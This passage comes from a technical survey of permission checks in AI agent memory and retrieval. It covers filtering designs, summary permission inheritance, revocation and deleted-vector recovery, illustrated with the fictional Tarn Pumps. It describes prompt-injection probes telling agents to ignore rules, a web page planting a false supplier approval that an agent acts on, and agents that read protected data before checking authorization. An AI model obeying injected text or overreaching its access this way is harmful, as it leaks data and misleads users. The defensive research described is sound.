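The usual remedy is to fetch more entries than the model needs. If 5% of entries are readable, the program has to fetch 200 on average to end up with ten readable ones, and a little over 300 to get ten in 95% of searches. Every fetched entry passes through whatever software runs before the filter, so fetching more increases the exposure described above.

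In practice, permissions and similarity are rarely independent. The formula can be too pessimistic because people mostly ask about their own work, and their own department's entries are more likely to match. It can also be too optimistic. For example, if forty pump makers share a store, a question about pressure tests will match entries from all forty.

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measures how much recall is lost when the permission check runs after the search. The test used OGX, an open-source framework that lets several tenants share one agent system. The program fetched five times as many passages as it needed, then removed those belonging to other tenants. Recall@5, the share of the passages belonging in the user's top five that the search puts there, was 1.000 with 100 passages in the store, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. At the largest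 size, the filter still prevented leaks, but the search was practically useless.

Liu found no loss of recall when permissions were checked after the search. A program generated 10,000 histories of private and group conversations, with up to eight entries about other people that competed with the right answer. The post-filter took the 20 best matches, removed the forbidden ones and kept five. Its Recall@5 was 0.972, the same as for a design that checked permissions first, and the two designs didn't differ in any history.

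The two results are compatible. If at most *F* forbidden entries outrank the *k*-th best readable one, fetching $k + F$ entries finds all *k*. Eight competitors were too few to fill Liu's 20 places, but thousands of passages from other tenants filled the window in OGX. For Ines, two forbidden entries outrank M2, so fetching four entries instead of three would have found it. To choose a safe window, a developer needs to know roughly how large *F* can get, and *F* tends to grow with the store.

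### Checking before the search

Pre-filtering applies the read rule first and ranks only what remains. Ines gets M1 and M2, and the scores of M7 and M8 don't affect the results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends the principle behind this, that the vector of a document a user can't access should not influence that user's results.

In a small store, the program simply compares the request with every readable vector, and skipping the forbidden ones saves work. Large stores use approximate nearest-neighbor search, which relies on an index, a data structure for finding most of the closest vectors without comparing the request with every vector. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common types of index.

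One is a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), in which each vector has links to similar vectors. The search starts at a fixed entry point, moves to neighbors that are closer to the request and keeps a list of the best candidates. A longer list makes the search more accurate but slower. The links don't depend on who is searching. Suppose the only route to M2 runs through M7, a forbidden vector about the same delay. The search can't reach M2 if it leaves out forbidden vectors altogether. Letting it pass through them without returning them makes M2 reachable, but in a large store they may fill most of the candidate list, and the search may stop before it has found enough readable vectors.

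The other type groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the request. If the entries Ines may read lie in other clusters, the search misses them unless it looks at more clusters, which takes longer. Filters therefore make an approximate index slower or less accurate, especially for people who may read few entries. Some newer indexes, such as ACORN, take filters into account when they build the graph. For a role with very few entries, the program can also skip the index. If a role may read 1% of a million vectors, comparing the request with all 10,000 gives an exact answer with a modest amount of computation.

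A search that passes through M7 doesn't release M7's text, but the forbidden vector can still affect which readable entries the search finds. Keyword search has a similar weakness, because it gives rare words more weight and usually measures rarity by counting words across the whole store. In Liu's design, forbidden entries can't take a place in the results, but their words are still included in these counts. Removing that influence would require separate counts for each audience.

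Checking permissions first can also improve the answers. In Liu's test, designs that checked first had a Recall@5 of 0.972, compared with 0.674 for searches without any permission check, because entries about other people took up places in the unchecked results. Ines's search missed the test failure for the same reason. On one type of question, the unchecked search's score fell from 0.974 with no competing entries to 0.616 with eight. The histories were synthetic, and Liu ranked entries by matching words rather than vectors, so the sizes of these effects may differ elsewhere.

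### Attribute-based gating in OGX

Arceo and Narsing's server checks permissions twice. Before the search, it compares the user's attributes, such as roles, teams and projects, with those of a whole collection, and refuses access unless a rule permits it. It then filters the individual passages, during the search if the database supports this and afterwards if it doesn't.

The test of the gate used three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without the gate, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden passage, and with it none did. The high rate without the gate follows almost directly from the test's design, since an unfiltered search for engineering documents will find engineering documents. The result with the gate is more informative because it shows that the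 gate's code worked in this setup.

Another 90 probes contained prompt injections, such as instructions to ignore the rules or claims to be someone else. Without the gate, 80% or 62% of them retrieved another tenant's data, depending on where the agent's control program ran, and none did with it. The wording of the request made no difference to the gate because it compares attributes and doesn't interpret the request.

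The gate added about 19 milliseconds to each search, including about 14 to contact the login server. The model took between 3 and 7 seconds when the system called it over the internet, so speed is a poor reason to leave out such a check.

Arceo and Narsing's guarantee depends on four assumptions. The login service must assign each user to the right tenant, nobody may change a document's ownership tags after the system stores it, and the database must apply filters correctly. The system must also check permissions before it builds the model's context, because the model may leak anything it receives. The experiment used documents with known owners and a simple stand-in for the login service, so it didn't test the first two assumptions.

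### Separate indexes and their storage cost

With a separate index for each tenant, Ines's request goes to Tarn's index, which doesn't contain M8. The search therefore can't return M8, however similar it is to her query, and no filter is needed to remove it. The program that selects the index must choose the right tenant for every request. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that gives each tenant its own database schema, a separate set of tables. An operator can then delete a departing customer's data by dropping the schema instead of searching for rows one by one.

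Even when indexes are separate, data can leak through shared software above them. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers recovered large parts of other users' queries from a shared service, and recommends disabling shared caches as well as separating the vector stores. A cached answer from Osprey would reach Ines in the same way even if the two companies' indexes were completely separate.

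Separating indexes by tenant adds little overhead when tenants share no entries, but the entries that different roles can read overlap much more. If Tarn's seven entries were split by role, an engineering index would hold two (M1 and M2), an HR index four (M1, M3, M4 and M7) and a finance index four (M1, M4, M5 and M6). That makes ten copies, or 1.43 times the storage, and any correction to M1 would have to be made in all three indexes. Jonas, the finance clerk with clearance 1, may read only M1 in the finance index, so he would still need a filter or an index of his own.

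Zhong and colleagues found in their experiments that one index per role took up 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Dividing the store further, by user or by combination of roles, could multiply storage by more than 50 while making searches less than twice as fast.

*HoneyBee* looks for a compromise between these extremes. It divides the documents *D* into overlapping partitions $\pi_j$, each with its own index, and solves

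$$\min_{\Pi} \; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} C(\Pi,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\sum_j |\pi_j|}{|D|} \le \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} R(\Pi,u) \ge \varepsilon$$

Here Π is the set of partitions, *U* the set of users, *C* the cost of a user's searches and *R* their recall. The operator sets α, the permitted multiple of the original storage, and ε, the lowest acceptable average recall. Large problems take too long to solve exactly, so the researchers approximate the solution step by step.

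The estimated work of searching one partition is the logarithm of its size multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the candidate list. Halving a partition of a million entries lowers the logarithm by only 5%, so most of the reduction in work has to come from shortening the candidate list. When a partition's users may read most of its entries, the search can collect fewer candidates and still have enough left after filtering.

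At best, *HoneyBee* searched six times as fast as PostgreSQL's row-level security on a shared index, using 1.4 times the storage. Partial duplication therefore looks worthwhile for a company with many roles. But a partition can still contain entries that some of its users aren't allowed to read, so *HoneyBee* still needs a permission filter to keep those entries from them.

Smaller partitions can also hide entries from people who have a right to see them. Liu tested a memory that could search only the current conversation's entries. Its Recall@5 was 0.740, compared with 0.972 for a shared memory with a permission check. When memory is split by conversation, a fact that Bob heard in a group chat isn't available in his private conversation with the agent.

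The worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the designs. It filters by metadata during the search, checks the results again afterwards and keeps a separate index only for the restricted class. Tarn could similarly keep Osprey's data in a separate index and use filters for its own departments, whose entries overlap.

Some researchers try to build the separation into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes such as Trans-RAG, which transforms vectors differently for each access policy so that a request matches only entries under the same policy. This reduces the need for tags during the search. But a vector can still reveal information about its text, so the fact that a request doesn't match it doesn't make it safe to share.

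### Enforcement inside the database

With row-level security, an administrator attaches a rule to a table, such as "return only rows that belong to the current user's tenant". The database applies the rule to every query from an ordinary account, even if a developer forgets to include the tenant filter.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared filtering in the application with filtering in the PostgreSQL database, using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. The first system kept vectors and metadata in separate tables, and the application merged and filtered the results. The second kept everything in one table and searched it with a single query. In 1,000 queries that simulated bugs in the application's filter, the first system leaked another tenant's documents in two queries (0.2%), and the second leaked none.

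The simulated fault is in the filter, so this is a failure of enforcement rather than of tagging. The rate depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate, so it isn't an estimate for real companies. The finding of zero leaks is also weak evidence by itself, because a system that leaked in 0.2% of queries would still have about a one in seven chance of no leaks in 1,000 queries.

The stronger argument is that a database can apply a rule even if the application omits it. But Budigi and Sirigiri's example query doesn't show this protection, because the application supplies the tenant and the user as conditions. A developer could leave them out, as with any other filter, and only a policy on the table prevents that mistake.

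The single table was also faster, taking 0.46 milliseconds instead of 1.77 for a typical search restricted by tenant and category. Both systems ran on PostgreSQL, though, and the comparison didn't include a specialized vector database.

A permission rule inside the database can be checked either before or after the search. Zhong and colleagues use PostgreSQL's row-level security as their example of post-filtering on a shared index, so it can have the recall and speed problems described above. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed that when databases search all the data and hide forbidden records afterwards, response times and ranking scores can reveal what those records contain. A developer who chooses row-level security for confidentiality therefore has to find out how the database carries out the search.

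### Whose permissions the search uses

All four designs require knowing who is asking. Suppose the agent uses the model to fill in the role for the search, and Ines writes "I've moved to HR, why is the release late?" The filter then correctly compares HR, the role she claimed, with accurate tags. If the model also fills in clearance 3, Ines gets M7.

The role should instead come from the authenticated session, the record that the server creates when Ines logs in. The server verifies her login, looks up her tenant, roles and clearance in the company's directory, and adds them to the search. The model can choose the search terms, but it can't set these fields. The clinic system of Thornton and colleagues goes further. Its gate never reads the text of the request and receives its policy from a separate authority that the assistant can't influence. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) likewise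 argues for keeping these decisions deterministic and outside the model, although a model can help people write and review the policy.

Which computer runs the check also matters. In Arceo and Narsing's experiment, the gate stopped every leak whether the agent's control program ran on the user's computer or on the server. But a user who tampers with the program on their own computer can make it skip the gated search and call an unfiltered one. Running the program on the server prevented this but added about three seconds to each request. A company that fully trusts all its users' computers may find the faster, user-side arrangement good enough.

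A less visible problem is that many agents connect to the database through a shared service account that can read everything, because this is simple to set up. The database then receives the request from "agent" rather than from Ines and applies the agent's permissions, so even perfect row-level security would return all eight entries. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and, by default, the table's owner from these policies. The server should therefore use an account with limited rights and pass on the identity of the person behind each request.

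This identity can get lost when one agent gives work to another. *EAIR* (2026) tested such handoffs in 90 runs with ten models. The requester's permissions weren't passed along with the task, but the receiving agent could ask whether the requester was authorized. Agents did so in only six runs, and always after they had read the protected data. The researchers deliberately created poor conditions, including a tool without permissions for individual fields and instructions to trust the other agent, so the result doesn't show how often agents would ask in ordinary systems. It suggests, though, that a company shouldn't count on agents to ask before they read protected data.

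It is better to send the requester's permissions with the task. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls for a check at every retrieval, based on the authority the agent has in the current workflow rather than on a fixed set of permissions. When Tarn's agent works for Ines, it should be able to read M1 and M2 but not the salary bands in M4, even if it could read those an hour earlier while working for Omar.

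*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, which describes a framework deployed in Microsoft Copilot Tuning, argues that all users in an interaction must have permission for any content the model uses. If Ines and Omar ask the agent a question in the same chat, it may use only M1. Omar also has access to M3, M4 and M7, but the agent can't use them because Ines would see the answer too.

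Liu's system applies this rule by getting the list of participants from the messaging service, which identifies them by email address, phone number or workspace account. A separate program matches these identifiers to people. If it can't establish who is present, the agent may use only public entries. This fail-closed rule prevents leaks but withholds entries from people entitled to see them. It also doesn't help when the program matches an account to the wrong person, because the filter then applies that person's permissions.

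### Searches that bypass the filter

An agent usually has several ways to read its memory. Besides searching by similarity, it may look up an entry by number, search for a keyword, count entries or follow a link from one entry to another. If the developer adds the permission check only to the similarity search, Ines could still receive M7 by another route, even with its tag intact. Liu's guarantee therefore requires every path from memory to the model to call the same check. Under it, a retry after a failed model call counts as a new request and must be checked again.

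Published descriptions of real failures of this kind can lack detail. Budigi and Sirigiri mention a production system that leaked documents from another tenant's namespace, but they don't name the company or explain the fault. They also say that bugs in application filters are among the hardest failures to detect, which is plausible because a forbidden entry can improve an answer. Ines would probably find the explanation in M7 more helpful than the bare date in M1, and might have no reason to report the failure.

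A second check on the finished context, just before the program calls the model, can catch an entry that arrived by an unfiltered path. This works only if every entry keeps its number and tags until that point. If an earlier step has merged the texts into one block, the program cannot tell which sentence came from M7. The second check also uses the same tags and identity as the first, so it would repeat any mistake in either.

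## Summaries, shared memories and changing permissions

People write the texts in a document store, so a tag can come from the author or the folder. An agent's memory also contains texts the agent writes itself, such as summaries of long conversations or notes on a customer. M7, one of these derived memories, mentions both a release date that everyone may read and a colleague's medical leave. Nobody at Tarn Pumps filed M7 and no folder has settings for it, so the program has to work out a tag when the agent writes it. Later, the agent may build further entries on M7, and the permissions on its sources, M1 and M3, may change.

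### Who may read a summary

A summary can repeat anything in its sources. The safe rule is therefore that a person may read a summary only if they may read every one of its sources. For a derived entry *d* with the set of sources *S(d)*,

$$\mathrm{read}(p,d) = 1 \iff \mathrm{read}(p,s) = 1 \ \text{ for every } s \in S(d)$$

A program can store the result as ordinary tags. The summary gets the highest sensitivity among its sources and only those roles that are on every source's list:

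$$L(d) = \max_{s \in S(d)} L(s), \qquad A(d) = \bigcap_{s \in S(d)} A(s)$$

If the sources belong to different tenants, nobody may read the summary. M1 has sensitivity 1 and allows all three roles, while M3 has sensitivity 3 and allows only HR. Their summary, M7, therefore gets sensitivity 3 and allows only HR, so Omar may read it but Ines may not. If a program combined the two role lists instead of keeping only the roles they share, an engineer with clearance 3 could read about Dana Ruiz's leave.

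Keeping only the shared roles is slightly too strict. Suppose a manager with clearance 2 belongs to both engineering and finance. She may read M2 (the failed pressure test) and M5 (the invoice), but the two memories have no role in common, so a summary of both would be stored with an empty role list and the program would deny it to her. The program can avoid this false deny by keeping both lists on the summary and requiring the reader to have a role from each.

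The rule also depends on a complete list of sources. Suppose Omar discusses Dana's leave with the agent, which then writes the note "Ask Lena to run the release checklist until April." The note doesn't mention the leave, but M3 was in the model's context and may have influenced it. M3 therefore counts as a source, and the engineers can't read a note they need. Asking the model which entries it used would give a shorter list, but the model could leave one out. In Liu's design, the program builds the list from the records it passed to the model, and the model can't edit the list. If the list is incomplete, the program either doesn't store the new entry or keeps it out of use.

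*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that tracks labels for each memory item. This is less restrictive than using one label for a whole session, where reading M3 once would restrict everything the agent wrote for the rest of the day. But the gain is small if M3's text stays in the context throughout a long conversation, because every later note then has M3 as a source.

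*SAFE-Mem* (2026) uses a similar rule for authority, limiting what a claim may justify to what its weakest source could.

### How quickly the audience shrinks

If the probability that a role is allowed to read each source is *s*, independently of the others, the probability that it is allowed to read a summary of *n* sources is $s^n$. A role that is allowed to read 80% of the entries would therefore be allowed to read about 11% of ten-source summaries ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$).

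| Share of entries the role may read | Summary of 2 sources | Of 5 | Of 10 | Of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

Summaries of summaries make this worse because every original source still counts. A monthly report built from ten weekly summaries, each with ten sources, has a hundred sources.

Permissions are usually correlated. If all ten sources come from one project and have the same tags, the role can read either all of them or none, and the chance stays at 80%. The number of different tags among the sources therefore matters more than the number of sources. A summary of one project will lose few readers, but a summary of the whole company's week may be off limits to everyone. At Tarn, a summary of M1 to M6 would combine an engineering-only entry with an HR-only entry, so none of the four employees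 could read it.

In Liu's setting, someone can always read the summary, because a personal agent's owner belongs to every audience. Liu compared the inheritance rule with a stricter one that refuses to store any entry with mixed sources. Derived entries stayed available in all eight test cases under the inheritance rule and in none under the stricter one. The stricter rule produces that zero by definition, and eight cases are too few to indicate how often people who need a real summary would be unable to read it.

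### Sharing more without breaking the rule

One remedy is to write separate summaries. Liu's version groups the sources by audience and writes one summary of each group. M1 to M6 have five combinations of tags, so Tarn would get five summaries, and each person would receive those they may read. No summary would link the delay to Dana's leave, but Omar's agent could still do so when it answers him, because it would have both facts in its context. The program must give the model only one group at a time, because if M3 is still in the context from the previous call, the summary for everyone may mention it.

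Another option is to remove the sensitive part and assign a less restrictive tag. M7 could become "The release slipped for staffing reasons", with sensitivity 1 and all three roles. The model wrote that sentence with M3 in its context, so the inheritance rule would still restrict it to HR. Somebody has to decide that the text is now harmless and make an exception. Even a well-redacted sentence can reveal too much in a small team, where Ines may know that only one person is away. A model that does the redacting may also leave hints, like those that let Holtzman and West's readers guess the secret word from short stories.

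A person can also approve the release. For example, Omar could read the redacted sentence and open it to engineering. In Liu's design, this approval covers one entry and one audience, and new entries built from that entry don't inherit the approval. Separate approvals also don't combine. If the owner shared a note with Alice and later approved it for Bob, the agent may use it in a conversation with either of them, but not in one with both. This cautious rule means that someone has considered every group that sees an entry.

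Approval works only if the approver has authority over all the sources, is allowed to read them and takes the time to do so. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend such a procedure based on their work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray laboratory in Illinois. Agents may propose new memories, but these become authoritative only after evaluation, expert review, versioning and approval, with a way to undo the change. Du, Yin and colleagues mostly want to ensure that the knowledge is correct, but reviewers could also check who should see it. Versioning would help with this, because approval of one text shouldn't carry over to an edited one.

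### Private and shared tiers in Collaborative Memory

In *Collaborative Memory*, Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several users work with several specialized agents and benefit from each other's earlier questions. Its permissions form two graphs that can change at any time. One links each user to the agents they may call, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as a database or a collection of documents.

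Entries, which they call fragments, are in one of two tiers. Private fragments are visible only to the user whose conversation produced them, while shared fragments can help others. Each fragment keeps a permanent record of when it was created, for which user, by which agents and with which resources. When agent *a* works for user *u* at time *t*, a fragment *m* is admissible if

$$\mathrm{agents}(m) \subseteq \mathrm{agents}(u,t) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{resources}(m) \subseteq \mathrm{resources}(a,t)$$

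The user must currently be allowed to call every agent that contributed to the fragment, and the agent must currently be allowed to use every resource that contributed to it. This applies the inheritance rule to agents and resources instead of individual sources.

Suppose Tarn had a project agent that may use only the engineering log and a personnel agent that may also use the HR files. If the personnel agent wrote M7 from both resources, Ines would fail both conditions because she may call only the project agent. Omar may call both agents, so he would get M7 from the personnel agent but not from the project agent, which may not use the HR files.

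Private fragments stay private because the search looks through the user's own fragments and the shared ones separately. The formula alone wouldn't protect them. The record of resources may also have a gap, because it lists only those the agents accessed while creating the fragment. If an agent answers from memory without reopening the HR files, a program that follows this definition literally would give the new fragment an empty resource list, and every agent would pass the second condition. To prevent this, the program has to copy the resource lists of all the fragments it reads.

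A read policy can change fragments before an agent sees them, and a write policy can change them before storage. In the experiments, the read policy returned admissible fragments word for word. The write policy consisted of two instructions to GPT-4o. For the private tier, the model extracted what would be useful to that user. For the shared tier, it extracted generally useful knowledge and removed "any user-specific details or personalized examples". The shared tier therefore relies on a model to redact, which has the weaknesses described above. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models can occasionally breach the policy.

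They ran three experiments.

| Experiment | Material | Users and permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 609 news articles, 2,556 questions | 5 users, who may all call all 6 agents | Up to 61% fewer resource calls than with separate memories |
| Unequal access | 200 business questions written by GPT-4o | 4 roles and 4 agents; only the strategy director may call all of them | Fewer resource calls; no correct answers to compare with |
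| Changing access | 100 science questions, repeated in each phase | 5 users and 5 agents; permissions first added, then removed | Accuracy rose as access grew and fell as it shrank |

The full-sharing experiment gives the clearest evidence that sharing saves work. The researchers varied the proportion of questions that users had in common from 0% to 75%. The saving was 61% when half the questions overlapped and 59% when three quarters did. They report an average accuracy above 0.90, which is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by question type. The upper bounds in that breakdown, obtained with human-selected evidence, average about 0.8 (0.98 for inference questions, 0.80 for comparisons and 0.56 for questions about time). Every user had full access, so this experiment doesn't test access control.

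The changing-access experiment comes closest to a test of revocation. Over several phases, the researchers added links until there were 25 and then gradually removed them. Their tables of calls show that users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. But these counts don't show whether a stored fragment from a forbidden resource entered the context. The fall in accuracy doesn't show this either, since a user who can no longer call the chemistry agent will answer fewer chemistry questions whether or not old fragments leak.

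These measurements therefore do not fully support the conclusion that the system maintains "strict privacy compliance". Checking the contexts for forbidden entries, as Liu did, would provide better evidence. Liu's two main designs produced 200,000 contexts without a forbidden entry, while a search without permission checks put at least one in 82% of its contexts.

### When permissions change

*Collaborative Memory* compares each fragment's record with the current graphs, so removing a link takes effect at the next request. Many other systems copy permissions into tags when they store an entry.

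| | Tags copied into the memory | Permissions looked up at each search |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering inside the search index | Straightforward | Difficult; usually a check on the results |
| When a new restriction applies | After the next import, once the program has updated the summaries | At the next search, unless a cache still has the old answer |
| If the source system is down | The search continues with old tags | The search has to wait or withhold entries |
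| Checks for a summary of ten sources | One | Up to ten |

The delay is the time from when the responsible person changes a permission to when every search follows the change. With copied tags, its maximum is

$$D_{\max} = I + P + C$$

where *I* is the interval between imports, *P* the time the program needs to update all affected tags, including those on summaries, and *C* the longest time that a cache keeps an old result. If Tarn imports permissions once a day, needs 20 minutes to update the tags and caches results for an hour, a change can take up to 25 hours and 20 minutes. If people's searches would return a newly restricted entry five times a day, that delay allows about five false permits. The same delay causes false denies when the change gives people more access.

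If Ines leaves engineering, Tarn doesn't need to edit any entries, because they list roles rather than names. But the server may have loaded her roles when she logged in. If so, and her session lasts eight hours, she can keep reading engineering entries until it ends, even if every tag in the memory is up to date. Closing her sessions when her role changes removes this delay.

A company can combine the two approaches by filtering with copied tags during the search and then checking the few remaining results against current permissions. This catches new restrictions quickly. It doesn't help when someone gains access to an entry, because filtering on the old tags removes that entry before the second check. The remaining errors are mostly false denies, which many companies will prefer to leaks.

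Looking up permissions can also go wrong when a source's text changes along with its permissions. Suppose the agent summarizes an HR report that mentions Dana's leave. HR then deletes the paragraph about the leave and opens the report to the whole company. Ines may now read the report, so the lookup also gives her the summary, which still mentions the leave. Her permission applies to the edited report, so the program has to record which version of each source the agent used.

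This requires a reliable path from every summary back to its sources. Margalit and colleagues call the loss of that path "provenance collapse". They tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, on 50 four-step chains of entries, and it traced all 50 back correctly in less than a second per step. This is encouraging, but if 6% of chains failed, a test of 50 would still find no failures about one time in twenty.

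The same study found two faults in MemClaw. When an agent requested an entry by its number, MemClaw initially checked the tenant but not the narrower permissions within it. A program that traces a summary back to its sources makes this kind of request, so it could have revealed entries that the search would withhold. The company fixed this fault during the study. The other fault came from a check for near-duplicates, which could reject a correction before it reached the program that looks for contradictions. For example, "The release moves to 24 March" looks almost identical to "The release moves to 17 March", so the memory might keep the outdated date.

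### Revocation counters in ClawMMU

Deleting a source can leave copies and summaries of it in caches, search indexes and saved checkpoints. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each memory when the agent uses it, so that the program doesn't have to find every copy first. The name refers to the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions each time the program accesses a computer's memory.

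Every entry has a revocation counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one when the owner revokes or corrects the entry. A derived entry records the counters of all its sources, including the sources of its sources. If $c_d(s)$ is the recorded counter for source *s* and $c(s)$ the current one, then

$$\mathrm{valid}(d) \iff c_d(s) = c(s) \ \text{ for every source } s$$

In the researchers' example, an agent summarizes an invoice whose counter is 0. The owner later learns that the invoice is forged and revokes it, which raises the counter to 1. When the agent retrieves the summary, the program compares 0 with 1 and stops accepting the summary's label. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't make the summary valid again.

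The method also solves the problem with the HR report, because the edit would raise the report's counter and invalidate the old summary. But correcting a typo would do the same. If each of a summary's 100 sources has an independent 1% chance of being corrected in a month, about 63% of such summaries become invalid that month. The agent would have to rewrite them often or go without them.

The counters go up when the owner revokes or corrects an entry, but the design doesn't mention raising them when the owner only changes who may read it. Tarn would need to count such changes too or look up the permissions separately. In *ClawMMU*, an invalid summary goes through the same check as new content, which assigns it a new label. This makes sense for a forged invoice, which the agent may still read but must not act on. It could be inadequate for Dana's medical leave, because a less trusted summary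 can still reveal the leave.

The design's inheritance rule also lets an agent use a derived entry only where it may use all of the entry's inputs. Hu and colleagues nevertheless state that *ClawMMU* doesn't guarantee the confidentiality of readable content. Its main purpose is to stop untrusted text from triggering actions such as payments. They haven't implemented it yet, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how often it would interrupt users. By their reading of other systems' published descriptions, MemTX already revokes derived memories but only partly protects against restored checkpoints, while TMA-NM and MemLineage carry labels into storage but don't revoke entries built from a bad source.

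None of these methods can undo what has already happened. If Ines read M7 this morning, revoking M3 this afternoon won't make her forget it. Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem.

### What remains after a deletion

Suppose HR deletes M3, the note about Dana's leave, at her request. The summary in M7 still contains the same information. Liu cites *Deployment-time memorization in foundation-model agents* (2026), which found deleted data remaining in derived memories. Under Liu's rule, when a source is deleted, the agent also stops using every entry derived from it, starting with the next call to the model. Liu didn't test this part of the design.

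A careless deletion can give more people access to M7. If HR deletes the note and the program calculates permissions from the sources it can still find, only M1 counts. M7 then gets sensitivity 1 and all three roles, so Ines can read about the leave. The program should withhold entries with missing sources. It can also keep a small record of the deleted entry, with its number and status but not its text.

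In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) examined how three widely used vector search systems delete entries. Many systems only mark an entry as deleted, because removing it from the HNSW graph would disturb the links that the search relies on. The entry no longer appears in the results, but its vector stays on the disk.

The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in a ChromaDB database and deleted 500. They could still read all 500 deleted vectors, practically unchanged, from the stored files. The FAISS index type they tested has no delete function. In the third system, Weaviate, the files grew after the deletion, which suggests that the vectors were still there, but the researchers couldn't extract them to confirm this.

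Someone with access to the files can use a model trained to turn vectors back into text. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted biographical entries. They also recovered 49.9% of the patients' surnames and 28.0% of the diagnoses from 1,000 invented clinical records, but none of the birth dates or record numbers.

These rates depend heavily on the kind of text and the embedding model. The standard reconstruction model recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. After further training on medical texts and a change in how the model generated text, the overlap with the original notes rose to 0.232 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was only 0.020 for vectors from an OpenAI embedding model that didn't match the reconstruction model. The attack requires access to the stored files or a backup, so an ordinary user like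 Ines couldn't carry it out through the agent. For Tarn, the main risks would be an insider at the supplier, a stolen backup or a badly configured storage account.

Vectors marked as deleted, like forbidden ones, can still affect which other entries a search finds. In a test with 1,000 entries, 95% of the result sets differed depending on whether the deleted entries were only marked as deleted or actually removed.

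Rebuilding the index without the deleted entries removes them from the current files but not from older backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted vectors and then destroying the key. In their tests, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and the reconstruction model could no longer recover any personal details. But the encrypted vectors remain in the graph and reduced recall of the top ten results from 100% to 90.4%, so a company would still have to repair or rebuild the index from time to time.

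The method works only if no copy of the key survives. An ordinary database deletion can leave the key in unused parts of the database file, so the researchers recommend keeping keys in separate, protected hardware. Destroying the key also doesn't protect older backups that contain the vectors from before they were encrypted. The system produces a signed record of each deletion, which an auditor can use to confirm that the procedure ran but not that every copy is gone.

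## Tags that limit what a memory may be used for

Petra asks the agent at Tarn Pumps to summarize a web page that compares suppliers of shaft seals. The page falsely states that Tarn has approved a firm called Orrin Seals, and the agent stores "Tarn Pumps has approved Orrin Seals" with its other notes. Three weeks later, Petra asks which supplier to order from, and the agent recommends Orrin because of that note.

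As with the email in M6, the read rule doesn't prevent this, because Petra is allowed to read the note. Deleting the note would go too far, because it is a fair record of what the page says and Petra may want to know that. The mistake is treating a stranger's statement as Tarn's own decision. *SAFE-Mem* calls this authority laundering, because the claim gains an authority that its source never had.

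Tarn's authority tags have only two values, "report only" and "action". But an agent uses memories to pick suppliers, answer questions about people and follow standing instructions, and a source good enough for one of these uses may not be good enough for another.

### Five kinds of claim

*SAFE-Mem* splits what the agent reads into claims, each a single statement. A language model assigns every claim a kind, according to what the agent would have to do if it accepted the claim. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are:

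| Kind | What the agent does if it accepts the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Reports what the source stated | The page ranks Orrin Seals first. |
| Attribute | Answers questions about the subject accordingly | Petra works in the Ghent office. |
| Preference | Makes choices for that person accordingly | Petra prefers delivery within a week. |
| Rule | Follows it on every matching occasion | Every order must quote a project number. |
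| Permission | Changes what it may do or whom it may trust | Orrin Seals is an approved supplier. |

The second label, authority, is the strongest kind of claim that the source may establish. A program sets it based on the channel the sentence arrived through, regardless of the wording. Petra's messages can establish anything up to a permission. Another person's remarks in a conversation can establish at most an attribute. A sentence from a web page, an email, a document or a tool result can establish only a description, even if it includes a claim that Petra wrote it.

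For a claim *c* with kind $\kappa(c)$ and authority $\alpha(c)$, the effective level is

$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c))$$

This follows Biba's integrity policy, in which information can't become more trustworthy than its source. The claim about Orrin Seals is tagged as a "permission", but it comes from a web page, so its effective level is "description".

The third label, scope, specifies whose affairs the authority covers. What Petra tells the agent applies to Petra but not to Omar. An instruction from Tarn's head of finance would likewise apply only to requests that concern the head of finance, so a company that wants department-wide rules would have to add scopes for departments.

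A derived claim gets the authority of its weakest source, so an answer based on a web page is stored in memory as a description. Only a user's explicit request to remember something can raise a claim's authority, and only to the kind named in the request. The *ClawMMU* design by Hu and colleagues is stricter. It treats the model as an untrusted source, so everything the model writes starts at the lowest level.

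### One claim, two requests

Suppose Petra's original message was "Remember that we only buy seals with a two-year warranty. Also, summarize this page." A model looks for requests to remember something in her sentences alone, without seeing the page. It finds one, and the system extracts the warranty rule from her words only. The memory then contains three claims:

| Claim | Source | Kind | Authority | Effective level |
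|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn buys only seals with a two-year warranty. | Petra | rule | rule | rule |
| The page ranks Orrin Seals first. | web page | description | description | description |
| Tarn has approved Orrin Seals. | web page | permission | description | description |

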